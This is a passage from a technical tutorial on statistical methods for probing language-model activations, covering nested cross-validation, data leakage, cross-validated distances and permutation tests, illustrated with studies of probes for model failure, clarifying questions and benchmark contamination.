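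In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold contains a single example. *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) recommends ten folds instead, because the leave-one-out estimate is nearly unbiased but can vary a lot from sample to sample. Leave-one-out also gives misleading scores when the classes are balanced. Removing one example puts its class in the minority among the remaining examples, so a classifier that ignores the activations and always predicts the majority class scores 0% instead of 50%.

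### Choosing settings with nested cross-validation

When a layer is chosen for having the highest test score, that score is usually higher than the layer's true accuracy. If 20 candidate layers all had a true accuracy of 50% and their results on 50 test items were independent, the best would score about 63% on average. Real layers resemble one another, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

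Varoquaux demonstrated this with scans of a person looking at faces and places. Swapping the labels in every other session made the expected accuracy 50%. Almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, smoothing and feature selection scored between 44% and 52% using all 12 sessions. The highest score was 57% with six sessions and 71% with four. An analyst who tried every combination on four sessions and reported only the best would appear to have found a real effect.

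Nested cross-validation avoids this by making the choice inside the training folds. For each outer fold, a second cross-validation runs on the remaining examples and compares the candidates. The analyst refits the best candidate on all of those examples and scores it once on the outer fold. Only the outer scores count as results. With 20 layers, five amounts of shrinkage and five folds at both levels, this takes 5 × (5 × 100 + 1) = 2,505 fits, which is practical because Fisher's method is fast. If the selected settings differ widely between outer folds, the data do not determine the best setting well, and reporting one "best layer" would be misleading.

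*Very Important Pool (VIP) genes*, a paper on selecting genes, distinguishes two degrees of bias. The bias is more severe when the analyst selects features on the whole dataset before cross-validating. It is milder when the analyst fits each candidate on training examples only, but uses the validation examples to pick the best one. Nested cross-validation removes both biases if the analyst makes every choice using only the outer training examples.

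A single test set can replace the outer folds when there is enough data. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes to predict whether a language model would solve a problem from its activations before it started answering. They chose the layer, token position and penalty by five-fold cross-validation within the training set, then scored the probes on separate test problems. For coding problems, they split the data by each model's release date, because a model may have seen older problems in its own training.

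Reusing a test set gradually weakens its protection against overfitting. If the analyst sees a poor test score, changes the prompt template and tests again on the same items, those items have influenced the choice of template even though the subspace was never fitted to them.

### Three sets when a probe follows the subspace

If the Fisher direction is the classifier, a training set and a test set are enough. But analysts often train a new probe on activations projected into the subspace, or on what remains after removing it. Naowarat and colleagues therefore use three disjoint sets: one to estimate the subspace, one to train the probe and one to test it.

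Suppose we want to tell two classes apart using a fitted subspace with two independent directions. The classes really differ along the first direction, with d′ = 2, where d′ is again the gap between class means in standard deviations. They differ along the second only by chance, but because the subspace was fitted to that noise, d′ is 4 on the fitted examples. A probe trained on those same examples gives the second direction twice the weight of the first. On new examples its d′ is 2/√5 = 0.89, for an accuracy of 67%. A probe trained on fresh examples would give the second direction no weight and reach 84%. Reusing the fitted examples to train the probe would therefore make the subspace look worse than it is, even if the test examples are new.

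Testing removal on the examples used to fit the subspace makes the subspace look better than it is. The erasure method LEACE makes the class means exactly equal in those examples, so a linear probe trained on them performs at chance, even if the means of new examples still differ. Naowarat and colleagues point out that earlier work on erasure often reused examples in this way, which guarantees that LEACE will show zero leakage. When they used three separate sets of examples, they found that some of the concept could still be decoded from unseen data after LEACE.

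Dividing 100 examples into three sets leaves only about 33 in each. Rotating the roles of the sets, so that every example serves once in each role, and averaging the results recovers some of the loss.

### How test examples contaminate the fit

Ambroise and McLachlan demonstrated contamination by applying Fisher's discriminant to gene activity. One dataset had measurements of 2,000 genes in 62 colon tissue samples, 40 of which were tumours. The other had measurements of 7,129 genes in 72 leukaemia samples of two types. Earlier researchers had reported that two or three genes were enough to classify such samples almost perfectly.

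To test this, Ambroise and McLachlan added genes one at a time, choosing each by the leave-one-out error on all the samples. They then compared this error with the error from ten-fold cross-validation that repeated the gene selection within each training set.

| Dataset | Error when all samples guide the selection | Error when selection is repeated in each fold |
|---|---|---|
| Colon | 6.5%, with three genes | about 15%, with more than seven genes |
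| Leukaemia | 0%, with three genes | about 5% |

Even the corrected figures may be slightly low, because they first narrowed each dataset to 400 genes using all the samples.

They also shuffled the colon labels 20 times, so that the genes contained no information about them, and selected genes for a support vector machine. With 128 genes, the leave-one-out error was close to zero, and with only eight it was about 10%. Repeating the selection in each fold gave errors of 40% to 45%, close to the 46% expected from guessing labels in their actual proportions, 40 of one and 22 of the other.

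If the test data were used to select features, splitting the data into training and test sets afterward does not remove the bias. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) used all their brain scans to select voxels (small volumes of the brain) that responded differently to any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered runs. The classifier identified both the kind of object a person saw and the task they were doing with over 90% accuracy, but the same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers.

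When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. Only the object finding was real, and the original scores could not have shown that. They also examined 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found that 57 contained at least one analysis that used the same data for selection and testing. They did not conclude that the main claims of all 57 were wrong, because the distortion may be small or the claim may not depend on the affected result.

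With activations, the equivalent error is to choose the layer, token position or number of dimensions on the full dataset and cross-validate only the final classifier. Selecting individual coordinates by how well they separate the classes is worse, because with 4,096 coordinates, many will separate them by chance.

Paraphrases can contaminate a test even when the analyst fits every step on the training folds. Suppose we have 20 questions with ten paraphrases each, and we label ten of the questions "true" and ten "false" at random. Activations have 4,096 independent, normally distributed coordinates, and paraphrases of the same question have a correlation of 0.5. If we assign paraphrases to folds at random, most paraphrases of each test question are in the training set. Each class's training mean then includes what the paraphrases of each of its questions have in common, which is easy to detect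 in so many dimensions. A classifier based on the difference between class means would therefore match the random labels on nearly every test paraphrase. If we hold out whole questions, its expected accuracy is 50%.

Treating related observations as independent is a common mistake. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

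An analyst should check for contamination if accuracy drops sharply when all examples from the same question are kept on one side of the split, or if the full analysis still scores well after the labels are shuffled. Another warning sign is a cross-validated score that falls as the dataset grows, because more training examples normally help a classifier, while the bias from selection shrinks with more data. Varoquaux found that brain-imaging studies with more participants generally reported lower accuracies, though larger groups are also more varied and may be harder to classify.

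### Accuracy, ranking and the held-out Fisher ratio

Held-out accuracy is the share of test examples that the classifier labels correctly. When classes differ in size, a classifier that ignores its input can still have high accuracy, so many analysts report balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies. If 90% of the test examples are true statements, a classifier that always answers "true" has an accuracy of 90% and a balanced accuracy of 50%.

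Both kinds of accuracy depend on the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, or AUROC) does not. It equals the probability that a random example of one class has a higher score than a random example of the other, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For normal classes with equal variance, the AUC is Φ(d′/√2), whereas the best accuracy for equally common classes is Φ(d′/2). With d′ = 2, the AUC is 0.92 and the accuracy is 84%. If a new prompt format moved every projection by the same large amount, accuracy could fall to 50% while the AUC stayed at 0.92, because the direction would still separate the classes and only the threshold would be wrong. In cross-validation, it is best to compute the AUC within each fold and average the results, because projections onto different folds' directions may have different scales.

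Neither measure distinguishes the concept from a nuisance variable that the training and test sets share. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probes, which predict whether a model will solve a problem, with a classifier that used only weighted word counts. For the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe had an AUC of 0.84 and the word-count classifier 0.64. On coding problems with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, however, the word-count classifier did slightly better, with 0.83 against the probe's 0.81. Without this comparison, the probe's 0.81 would have looked like good evidence that the activations encode the model's chance of success.

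The held-out Fisher ratio takes the direction w from the training examples and the two covariances from the test examples:

J_test(w) = wᵀS_B^test w / wᵀS_W^test w.

The Fisher ratio on the test examples measures the size of the separation, which is useful when accuracy is close to 100%. It is biased slightly upward because two test means will differ a little by chance, and squaring the difference makes it positive. Without a true difference, the ratio averages about (K − 1)/n_test, or roughly 0.02 for two classes and 50 test examples. The bias can be far larger on the fitted examples. In the earlier case with 100 dimensions, 100 examples per class and no true difference, the Fisher ratio of the fitted direction was about 1.

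### A distance that averages zero when there is no difference

We can remove this remaining bias by never multiplying a noisy difference by itself. Split the examples into independent halves, A and B, compute the difference between class means in each, and combine them as

δ̂_Aᵀ S_W⁻¹ δ̂_B.

Using the same difference on both sides would give the ordinary estimate of the squared Mahalanobis distance, Δ². To see what the split achieves, write δ̂_A = δ + e_A and δ̂_B = δ + e_B, where δ is the true difference and the errors average zero. The product expands to

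δᵀS_W⁻¹δ + δᵀS_W⁻¹e_B + e_AᵀS_W⁻¹δ + e_AᵀS_W⁻¹e_B.

If the two errors and S_W are independent of one another, the last three terms average to zero. The expected score is then δᵀE[S_W⁻¹]δ, which is zero when the classes have the same mean. If both differences came from the same examples, the last term would be eᵀS_W⁻¹e, which is never negative and so would inflate the average.

A single estimate can be negative, because if the true difference is zero, the errors in the two halves are as likely to point in opposite directions as in the same direction. Negative estimates should stay in the results, since replacing them with zero would bring back an upward bias.

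In the earlier example with 4,096 independent coordinates and 20 examples per class, suppose for simplicity that we know the within-class covariance exactly. When there is no true difference, the cross-validated distance averages zero instead of 409.6, with a standard deviation of about 13, or about 9 after averaging over many ways of halving the data. If the true means are 5 units apart, the ordinary estimate averages 434.6, while the cross-validated one averages the correct squared distance of 25. The cross-validated estimate then has a standard deviation of about 10, so such a difference would usually be detectable, even though so few examples give a poor estimate of its direction.

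The condition on S_W is easy to violate. Suppose we compute S_W from deviations around class means taken over both halves. Let δ̂ be the average of δ̂_A and δ̂_B, and let η be half their difference. Then

δ̂_Aᵀ S_W⁻¹ δ̂_B = δ̂ᵀS_W⁻¹δ̂ − ηᵀS_W⁻¹η.

With equal halves and no true difference, the two terms on the right should cancel on average, but the distance averages more than zero because any gap between the halves now counts as within-class scatter. This makes S_W too large along η and the subtracted term too small. The error can be very large when d is much larger than n and the ridge is small, because η lies entirely in dimensions where the sample has scatter, while most of δ̂ lies in dimensions where the sample has none.

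One solution is to compute the deviations around each half's own class means, which makes S_W independent of both differences for normal data. Another is to estimate S_W from half A alone. S_W may then depend on δ̂_A, but the score still averages zero when there is no true difference, because δ̂_B is independent of both S_W and δ̂_A and averages zero.

Neuroscientists often call this the crossnobis distance and cite Walther and colleagues (2016) for it. Allefeld and Haynes (2014) had already defined a version for any number of classes, the "pattern distinctness", in *Searchlight-based multi-voxel pattern analysis of fMRI by cross-validated MANOVA*.

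D = tr(Σ_BΣ_W⁻¹).

This is the sum of the Fisher ratios, so for two equally common classes it is Δ²/4. They estimate it by leaving out one scanning run at a time, taking one set of mean differences from the left-out run and the other from the remaining runs. They compute S_W from the remaining runs only, and multiply by a factor equivalent to (ν − d − 1)/ν in the earlier notation to correct the inflation from inverting S_W. Activations with 4,096 dimensions would usually require reducing the dimensions or shrinking S_W first. The estimate still averages zero when the class means do not differ, but the size of a real effect then depends on the shrinkage.

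Allefeld and Haynes prefer D to accuracy because accuracy also depends on how many examples the classifier learned from, which makes studies hard to compare. In their simulation with 123 voxels, a test based on D detected a real effect 79% of the time at a 5% false positive rate. Tests based on accuracy detected it 53% or 55% of the time, depending on the version. But on real scans of people viewing four categories of object, accuracy appeared more sensitive, so the choice between them shouldn't be based on statistical power alone.

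### How far off a held-out accuracy can be

A clean split removes bias but leaves sampling error. If a fixed probe labels 30 of 50 independent, balanced test items correctly, its accuracy is 0.60. The probability of getting 30 or more right by tossing a coin is about 0.10, so this result is weak evidence that the probe does better than chance. The probe would need at least 32 correct answers for a one-sided p-value below 0.05. Detecting a true accuracy of 0.60 at that level with 80% probability takes about 150 items.

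With 200 independent items, an accuracy of 0.60 has a p-value of about 0.003. If the 200 items are instead ten paraphrases of each of 20 questions, and the probe's correctness has a correlation of 0.5 between paraphrases of the same question, they are equivalent to only about 36 independent items, as calculated earlier. The p-value for the same accuracy is then about 0.11.

Cross-validation adds further uncertainty, because a different sample would also change the classifier. To measure this, Varoquaux trained support vector machines on simulated data, where their true accuracy was about 75%, and compared their cross-validated accuracy with their accuracy on 10,000 new examples. The table lists his rules of thumb, which also draw on real brain scans, alongside the range expected from the binomial distribution alone. Both ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

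| Examples | Binomial range for a true accuracy of 75% | Varoquaux's margin |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60–87% | ±15 points |
| 100 | 68–82% | ±10 points |
| 300 | 71–79% | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | 73–77% | ±3 points |

The margins can be even larger if the observations are correlated or the classifier is unstable. Varoquaux reviewed 642 brain-imaging studies with a median sample size of 89, and many studies of activations have no more independent prompts than that.

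Researchers often compute the error bar on a cross-validated score by dividing the standard deviation across folds by the square root of the number of folds. This assumes the folds are independent, but in five-fold cross-validation any two training sets share three-quarters of their examples, and every test example also appears in the training sets of the other four folds. An unusual sample can therefore shift all five scores in the same direction, and that shared shift does not show up in the spread between them.

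If the scores of k folds have correlation ρ, the usual formula gives on average about

√[(1 − ρ)/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)]

of the true standard error. With five folds, a correlation of only 0.17 reduces this to 0.7. Varoquaux found a factor of 0.7 in the best case in the simulations, so the real error bars were at least 1.4 times as wide as the formula suggested. *Validating the Validation* (2019) adapted these simulations to the AUC and also found that error bars on cross-validation averages are often too narrow. Repeating the cross-validation with new random splits averages out the luck of the split, but the sample stays the same, so most of the uncertainty remains.

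### A probe with 100 prompts and 8,192 dimensions

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, faced these problems with Llama 3.3 70B. The prompts asked for something mildly at odds with the values developers commonly train into models, such as a message with an unkind premise. Llama responded to 42 of the 100 prompts with a clarifying question and to the other 58 in some other way. Jalal-Kamali wanted to know whether the activation at the last prompt token, before Llama had written anything, predicted which it would do.

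Each prompt supplied one activation with 8,192 dimensions at every fourth layer, so a linear probe could fit the labels perfectly even if they were unpredictable. Jalal-Kamali therefore used stratified five-fold cross-validation, which leaves about 80 prompts for training and 20 for testing in each fold. The probe was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and Jalal-Kamali set the strength of the penalty by an inner cross-validation. The score was balanced accuracy, since always predicting the larger class would be right 58% of the time.

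Balanced accuracy rose from 0.63 at layer 0 to 0.74 at layer 20, and was between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, with a peak of 0.866. Every layer from the fourth onwards did better than the same procedure on shuffled labels. The peak is probably a little too high because it is the best of about 20 layers, but the long plateau suggests that the choice of layer matters little here. By Varoquaux's rule of thumb, a score from 100 examples could be off by about 0.10 in either direction.

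A high score could reflect ambiguity in the prompts, since an ambiguous request invites a clarifying question. To check this, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on activations from Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model that had not produced the responses. That probe scored 0.72 at the deepest layer tested. Most of the smaller model's success must come from the prompts, and Jalal-Kamali acknowledges that the larger model's lead of 14 points may arise partly because it represents the prompts in more detail. The lead is also imprecise, since the binomial formula would give it a standard error of about six points if the errors of the two scores were independent. Both probes used the same prompts, so a paired comparison would be more informative.

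For steering, Jalal-Kamali took the difference between class means at layer 40 from one half of the prompts and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The test AUCs were 0.89 and 0.96. A ridge-regularised direction gave 0.96 and 0.91, which is no clear improvement with 50 prompts in each test half. Jalal-Kamali chose layer 40 from the middle of the plateau, which was located using all 100 prompts, so the choice of layer was not independent of the test prompts. This probably had little effect on the AUCs because the plateau is so flat.

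The two methods differed much more in how well their directions agreed between the two halves than in their scores. The cosine similarity between the halves was 0.82 for the mean differences and 0.29 for the ridge-regularised directions. Two samples can therefore give largely different directions that classify new prompts about equally well.

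## Permutation tests against shuffled labels

To judge a held-out score, we need to know how high it could be if the labels were unrelated to the activations. For a fixed probe and independent test items, we can calculate this from the binomial distribution. That calculation isn't valid for a cross-validated score, because the folds share training examples. An analysis that also chooses a layer and a ridge penalty has many chances to score well by luck. A permutation test estimates how high the score could be by repeatedly shuffling the labels and rerunning the same analysis.

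### The algorithm and the p-value

1. Run the complete analysis with the real labels and record the held-out statistic T, such as the cross-validated balanced accuracy.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples, leaving the activations as they are.
3. Rerun every step that uses labels, including the stratified folds, any feature selection, the amount of shrinkage, the choice of layer and the fit itself. Record the new statistic T_b.
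4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled results.
5. Compute

p = (1 + number of shuffles with T_b ≥ T) / (B + 1).

If 4 of 999 shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, p = 5/1,000 = 0.005.

The formula adds 1 to both counts because the real labelling is one of the possible labellings. If labels and activations are unrelated, T comes from the same distribution as the shuffled results, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values. A p-value of 0.005 or less then occurs at most 0.5% of the time. Without the added 1s, p would be 0 whenever T exceeded every shuffled result, but a finite number of shuffles cannot justify a p-value of 0.

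With B shuffles, the smallest attainable p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.001 for 999 shuffles and 0.05 for 19. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) used the same formula and reached this limit in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*. Each hidden unit in a transformer's feed-forward layers has one vector that determines when it responds and another that it adds to the residual stream. They kept both sets of vectors but shuffled the pairings. In every network they trained, the real pairing scored higher than all the shuffled ones, so the p-value shows only that 999 shuffles were too few to produce a match.

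The p-value also varies from run to run. If the exact value over all possible labellings is 0.005, an estimate from 999 shuffles has a standard error of about 0.002. This variation matters only when the p-value is near a threshold, where more shuffles help. A small sample also limits how low the p-value can go, however many shuffles are used. With four examples in each of two classes, there are 70 possible labellings, and swapping the names of the classes usually leaves the statistic unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is about 2/70 = 0.029.

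We must refit the direction to each set of shuffled labels. In the earlier example with 100 dimensions, 100 examples per class and no true difference, the fitted direction classified 84% of its training examples correctly. If we kept that direction and shuffled the labels only for scoring, the shuffled accuracies would average 50% with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so 84% would look like strong evidence of a difference. The shuffled accuracies also average about 84% when we refit the direction each time.

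Refitting for each shuffle gives the shuffled labels the same opportunity to overfit as the real ones, so the test is valid even for scores on the fitted examples. But when d ≥ n − 1, every labelling allows perfect separation, so these scores are useless. All the shuffles tie with the real result and p = 1, even if the concept is present. Scores on held-out examples can still distinguish the real labels from the shuffled ones.

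### Exchangeability

The argument about ranks requires exchangeability, which means that if the null hypothesis is true, shuffling the labels doesn't change the joint distribution of labels and activations. It doesn't require normal data or a large sample. Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey (2025), in *Cheap Permutation Testing*, describe exact control of false positives in finite samples as a main attraction of these tests. (Their own tests make a random decision when there is a tie at the threshold, which makes the error rate exactly 5%. The formula above counts ties against the real labels, so its error rate can be slightly lower.)

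With two classes, the null hypothesis is that activations have the same distribution in both, which is stricter than equal class means. Suppose a coordinate has mean zero in both classes, with variance 1 in a class of 180 examples and variance 9 in a class of 20. The difference between the sample means has variance 1/180 + 9/20 = 0.46. Shuffling gives both groups the pooled variance of 1.8, so the difference between their means has variance 1.8 × (1/180 + 1/20) = 0.10. A two-sided permutation test of the mean difference at the 5% level would reject about 36% of the time, even though the class means are equal.

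We can correctly conclude from such a rejection that the distributions differ, but not that their means do. With 100 examples in each class, both variances would be 0.10 and the problem would almost disappear, which is another reason to balance the classes.

### Shuffling by question or within strata

In the earlier example, there are 20 questions with ten paraphrases each, and ten questions are labeled "true" and ten "false". If we shuffle all 200 labels individually, paraphrases of the same question get different labels, which never happens in the real data. With a correlation of 0.5 between paraphrases, the real difference between class means along any coordinate has about 5.5 times the variance of the shuffled differences. A nominal 5% test on a single coordinate would then reject about 40% of the time when the labels are meaningless. With 4,096 independent coordinates, a test of the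 squared distance between the means would reject almost every time.

The solution is to shuffle the 20 question labels and give all ten paraphrases the label of their question. This still allows 184,756 labellings. With six questions, three in each class, there would be only 20 labellings, and the p-value could not fall below 0.1 if swapping the class names leaves the statistic unchanged.

If each question instead supplies one correct and one incorrect answer, we should shuffle within questions by swapping the two labels with probability 1/2. Shuffling freely would give some questions two "correct" answers, and the error would then be in the other direction. Whatever a question's two answers share cancels out of the real mean difference but not out of the shuffled ones. If paired activations have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the shuffled differences is about ten times too large,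 and the test could easily miss a real effect.

Shuffling within strata also controls for a known nuisance variable. In the earlier example of statements about cities and chemistry, 80% of the city statements are true and 80% of the chemistry statements are false, so a classifier that recognises only the topic is right 80% of the time. If we shuffle freely, its accuracy falls to about 50%, so its real score looks highly significant. If we shuffle labels only among statements on the same topic, each topic keeps its proportion of true statements. The classifier then still scores 80% on every shuffle, so the real score must exceed 80% to count as evidence.

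In that example, the real difference in class means is (6, 1), and the within-topic shuffles average (6, 0.36). Every shuffle keeps the topic difference of 6, so it no longer contributes to the evidence. Shuffling within topics requires labels to be exchangeable within each topic. For a numeric variable such as prompt length, an analyst can use narrow bins as strata, but differences in length within a bin can still have an effect. As a check, Oh and colleagues use a similar restriction, shuffling their pairings only among hidden units with similar activity and output size.

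Some restricted shuffles also take less computation. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues divide n examples into s bins of equal size and shuffle the labels of whole bins. For statistics built from pairs of examples, such as the squared distance between class means, they store one sum for each pair of bins. The computation for B shuffles then grows with Bs² instead of Bn². With 10,000 examples in 100 bins, each shuffle takes about 10,000 times fewer operations. They prove that the test keeps nearly the same power even if the number of bins does not grow with the sample. Putting all the paraphrases of a question in one bin would shuffle the labels by question with equally little computation, but the shortcut doesn't apply to a pipeline that refits a probe in every fold.

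### The highest score over all layers

An analyst who tests 20 layers separately at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive if the layers are independent. Real layers are correlated, so the true figure is lower but hard to calculate. The permutation test makes the calculation unnecessary if each shuffle repeats the search:

T = max_ℓ A_ℓ and T_b = max_ℓ A_ℓ^(b),

where A_ℓ is the held-out score at layer ℓ. Each shuffle must use the same shuffled labels at every layer, because this preserves the correlations between layers. The analyst then compares the best real score with the best score from each shuffle. The same applies to searches over token positions or numbers of dimensions.

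Comparing every layer's real score with the distribution of T_b also gives each layer its own p-value, with at most a 5% chance of any false positive across all layers. If some layers have much more variable scores than others, they will produce most of the maxima and make the test insensitive in the other layers. Standardising each layer's scores by the mean and standard deviation of its shuffled scores reduces this problem.

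Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, report figures showing the effect of the search. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four styles (textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial). They then trained logistic probes on 400 of the textbook pairs to recognise correct answers, using the last question token at every second layer of four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the probes on the other 100 questions.

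Probes retrained on shuffled training labels had an average AUC of 0.488 over all layers, models and styles, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Taking only the best layer for each of the 16 combinations of model and style raised the average to about 0.56, with a range of 0.497 to 0.622. With real labels, the reported range was 0.71 to 0.77.

Choosing the best layer can account for much of the difference between 0.488 and 0.56. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect test answers, the AUC of a probe with no predictive power has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the best of 15 independent layers would average about 0.57. The average with shuffled labels for the textbook style was somewhat lower, at 0.54, as expected if layers resemble one another.

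A best-layer AUC of 0.60 would therefore seem high compared with 0.488 but unremarkable compared with the best-layer results from shuffled labels. Most of the real scores are well above both, but the results for the clinical notes are less clear. On the held-out questions, their real AUC averages only 0.631, compared with 0.578 for the best layers with shuffled labels. Judging a gap that small would require the distribution of best-layer scores over many shuffles. Mishra and colleagues use the shuffled labels as a sanity check rather than to calculate a p-value.

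### Subtracting a nuisance classifier and avoiding the refits

*Excess Separability* (Florian Braun, 2026; not the Braun who studied steering vectors) applies the maximum over layers to the harder problem of detecting benchmark contamination, which here means that a language model saw the test questions during training. A probe is trained to distinguish the activations for suspect questions from those for reference questions that the model has not seen. If the two sets also differ in topic or style, the probe will use that difference.

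Braun therefore trains a second classifier on features that should contain no trace of the model's memory. They include the average of the token vectors before the first layer, short character sequences, text length and punctuation, and how probable another language model finds the text. The natural statistic is then

T = max_ℓ (BA_ℓ − BA_nuis),

where BA_ℓ is the balanced accuracy of the probe at layer ℓ and BA_nuis that of the nuisance classifier. Each shuffle recomputes both with the same labels, takes the maximum again and enters the usual formula for p.

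With 25 layers, five folds and 1,000 shuffles, this would normally require 125,000 probe fits. Braun avoids them by using ridge regression on labels coded as +1 and −1, because its predictions are linear in the labels. Let X contain the training activations for the fold that leaves out example i. The held-out prediction for i is

xᵢᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ

multiplied by the training labels. Putting one such row for each example into a matrix Π, with zeros for examples in the same fold, gives all the held-out predictions at once as Πy. The matrix contains no labels, so one can build it once and multiply it by each new set of shuffled labels. (It is not a projection in the earlier sense, because Π² generally differs from Π.)

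For 1,000 questions in each set and 2,048 dimensions, building the matrix took 6.5 seconds and running 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds. Refitting the probe for each shuffle was projected to take 1.9 hours. The method also works for a two-class Fisher discriminant with a ridge, since ridge regression on the labels gives the same direction when the activations are centred.

The shortcut requires a Π that does not depend on the labels. Braun chooses λ on an inner split of the training folds. If that choice uses the labels, Π depends on them through λ, and multiplying by a fixed Π no longer reruns the complete analysis. To avoid this, an analyst can fix λ in advance, or build a matrix for each candidate λ and repeat the choice in every shuffle.

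Subtracting the nuisance score failed in simulations. Braun generated activations with 96 dimensions and 12 layers, in which the two sets of questions differed only on the surface and involved no memorisation. The table shows how often each statistic wrongly indicated memorisation at the 5% level, for different numbers of nuisance features.

| Statistic | 96 features | 400 features | 1,200 features |
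|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Maximum of BA_ℓ − BA_nuis | 3% | 53% | 99% |
| Contrast between layers | 2% | 0% | 2.5% |

With more features, the nuisance classifier had more weights to estimate from the same questions, so its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%. Subtracting this lower accuracy removed too little of the surface difference. Shuffling the labels cannot correct for this, because it reduces both classifiers to chance, and the gap between them nearly disappears however well the nuisance classifier does on the real labels.

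The contrast in the last row is a weighted sum of the layers' accuracies whose weights add up to zero, so BA_nuis, which is the same for every layer, cancels out. The contrast measures whether the two sets become easier to distinguish with depth, not whether the probe can distinguish them at all. It can give false positives if surface differences become easier to detect in later layers. When Braun simulated this with a 50% increase over the depth of the network, the false positive rate was 72%. Subtracting the contrast between two halves of the reference set, neither of which the model has seen, reduced the rate to 5%.

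Braun also compared the permutation test with a bootstrap that resampled questions but kept the fitted probe. With no memorisation in the data, the bootstrap rejected the null hypothesis 3.0% to 8.7% of the time, and the permutation test 2.0% to 2.5%. The bootstrap rejected more often because it accounts for variation in the test questions but not in the fit. These rates come from a small number of simulated datasets, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

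The same problem later affected the permutation test itself. Braun tested a model whose developers had inserted a random part of a benchmark into its training data, either 7 or 50 times. Because the selection was random, the labels were exchangeable by design. One of four tests gave p = 0.0075, oddly for the version with only 7 copies. But the shuffles had held the correction from the reference set fixed, although it depended on a random split. Over eight splits, the correction varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the shuffled statistic. Including this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745, and Braun no longer treated the result as a detection.

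The same paper includes a safeguard that would suit almost any analysis of activations. It involves randomly splitting a set of examples with the same label into two groups, giving the groups different labels, and running the complete test. Over 20 such splits, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most are small, the test is faulty.

### What different nulls rule out

Shuffling labels is one of several ways to build a null distribution. Each kind of randomisation destroys one feature of the data and keeps the rest, and the destroyed feature determines what rejecting the null means.

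| Null | What the analyst randomises | Explanation a rejection counts against | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Which example has which label | The score is due to chance, overfitting or the search over settings | A nuisance variable predicts the labels |
| Control task | The label of each word or other recurring input | The probe could learn any labelling of these inputs | A nuisance variable predicts the labels |
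| Random subspaces of equal rank | The directions in the subspace | Any subspace of this size would do as well | Any directions with high variance would do as well |
| Matched spectrum | The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix, keeping its eigenvalues | The eigenvalues alone explain the result | The directions represent something related to the concept |

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to test whether a probe learns a labelling from its training data or uses information already present in the activations. In a control task for words, each word gets an arbitrary label and keeps it every time it occurs. A probe can therefore do well on new sentences by memorising each word's label. Ordinary shuffled labels have no such pattern, so even a very flexible probe scores at chance on new examples. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control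 task. A probe with 97% on the real task and 95% on the control task has a selectivity of two percentage points, even though the 97% would be highly significant in a permutation test.

Control tasks need inputs that recur in both the training and test sets. If every statement occurs only once, there is nothing to memorise, and a control task is the same as shuffling labels. Braun uses "control task" in this sense, with labels drawn at random for each question, and treats a score above chance as a sign of an error in the standardisation or the folds.

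Comparing a subspace with random subspaces of the same size tests whether the concept is located there in particular. Suppose the classes are 16 standard deviations apart in 4,096 dimensions and the scatter is equal in every direction. Sixteen random directions would retain, on average, 1/256 of the squared separation, leaving the classes about one standard deviation apart. Given enough test examples, a probe in that subspace would beat shuffled labels, even though the subspace was chosen at random. In Tanvir and Zhong's comparison of paraphrases, for example, the covariance method did far better than chance but no better than a random subspace of the same size.

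As the language subspaces of Punglia and colleagues showed, random directions are a weak comparison when the fitted subspace captures a lot of variance. Random subspaces with similar variance, or the leading principal components, are a stricter test. (Eigenvalues and the overlap between two subspaces need nulls of their own, which matter when deciding how many dimensions to keep.)

### Matched-spectrum randomisation in 17 models

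When whitening improves a result, the cause could be either the eigenvalues or the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) separated the two in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*. Building on the work of Park and colleagues, they tested whether whitening helps transfer a concept direction from one language to another within a model. They used the covariance of the stored word vectors for each language, not a within-class covariance of activations.

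Their method whitens the direction v with the source language's covariance, rotates it to match the target language, and reverses the whitening with the target's covariance:

v_new = Σ_target^(1/2) Qᵀ Σ_source^(−1/2) v.

The score is the cosine between v_new and the direction computed directly in the target language. The null scores come from replacing each covariance UΛUᵀ with VΛVᵀ, where Λ contains the original eigenvalues and V is a random rotation. They use five random seeds for each of 17 models and four pairs of languages.

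Real whitening beat rotation without whitening in 50.3% of comparisons, with an average gain of 0.0009 in the cosine. The randomised version did so in 51.0%, with an average gain of 0.0010. A paired t-test of the difference gave p = 0.95, so there is no evidence that the real eigenvectors help.

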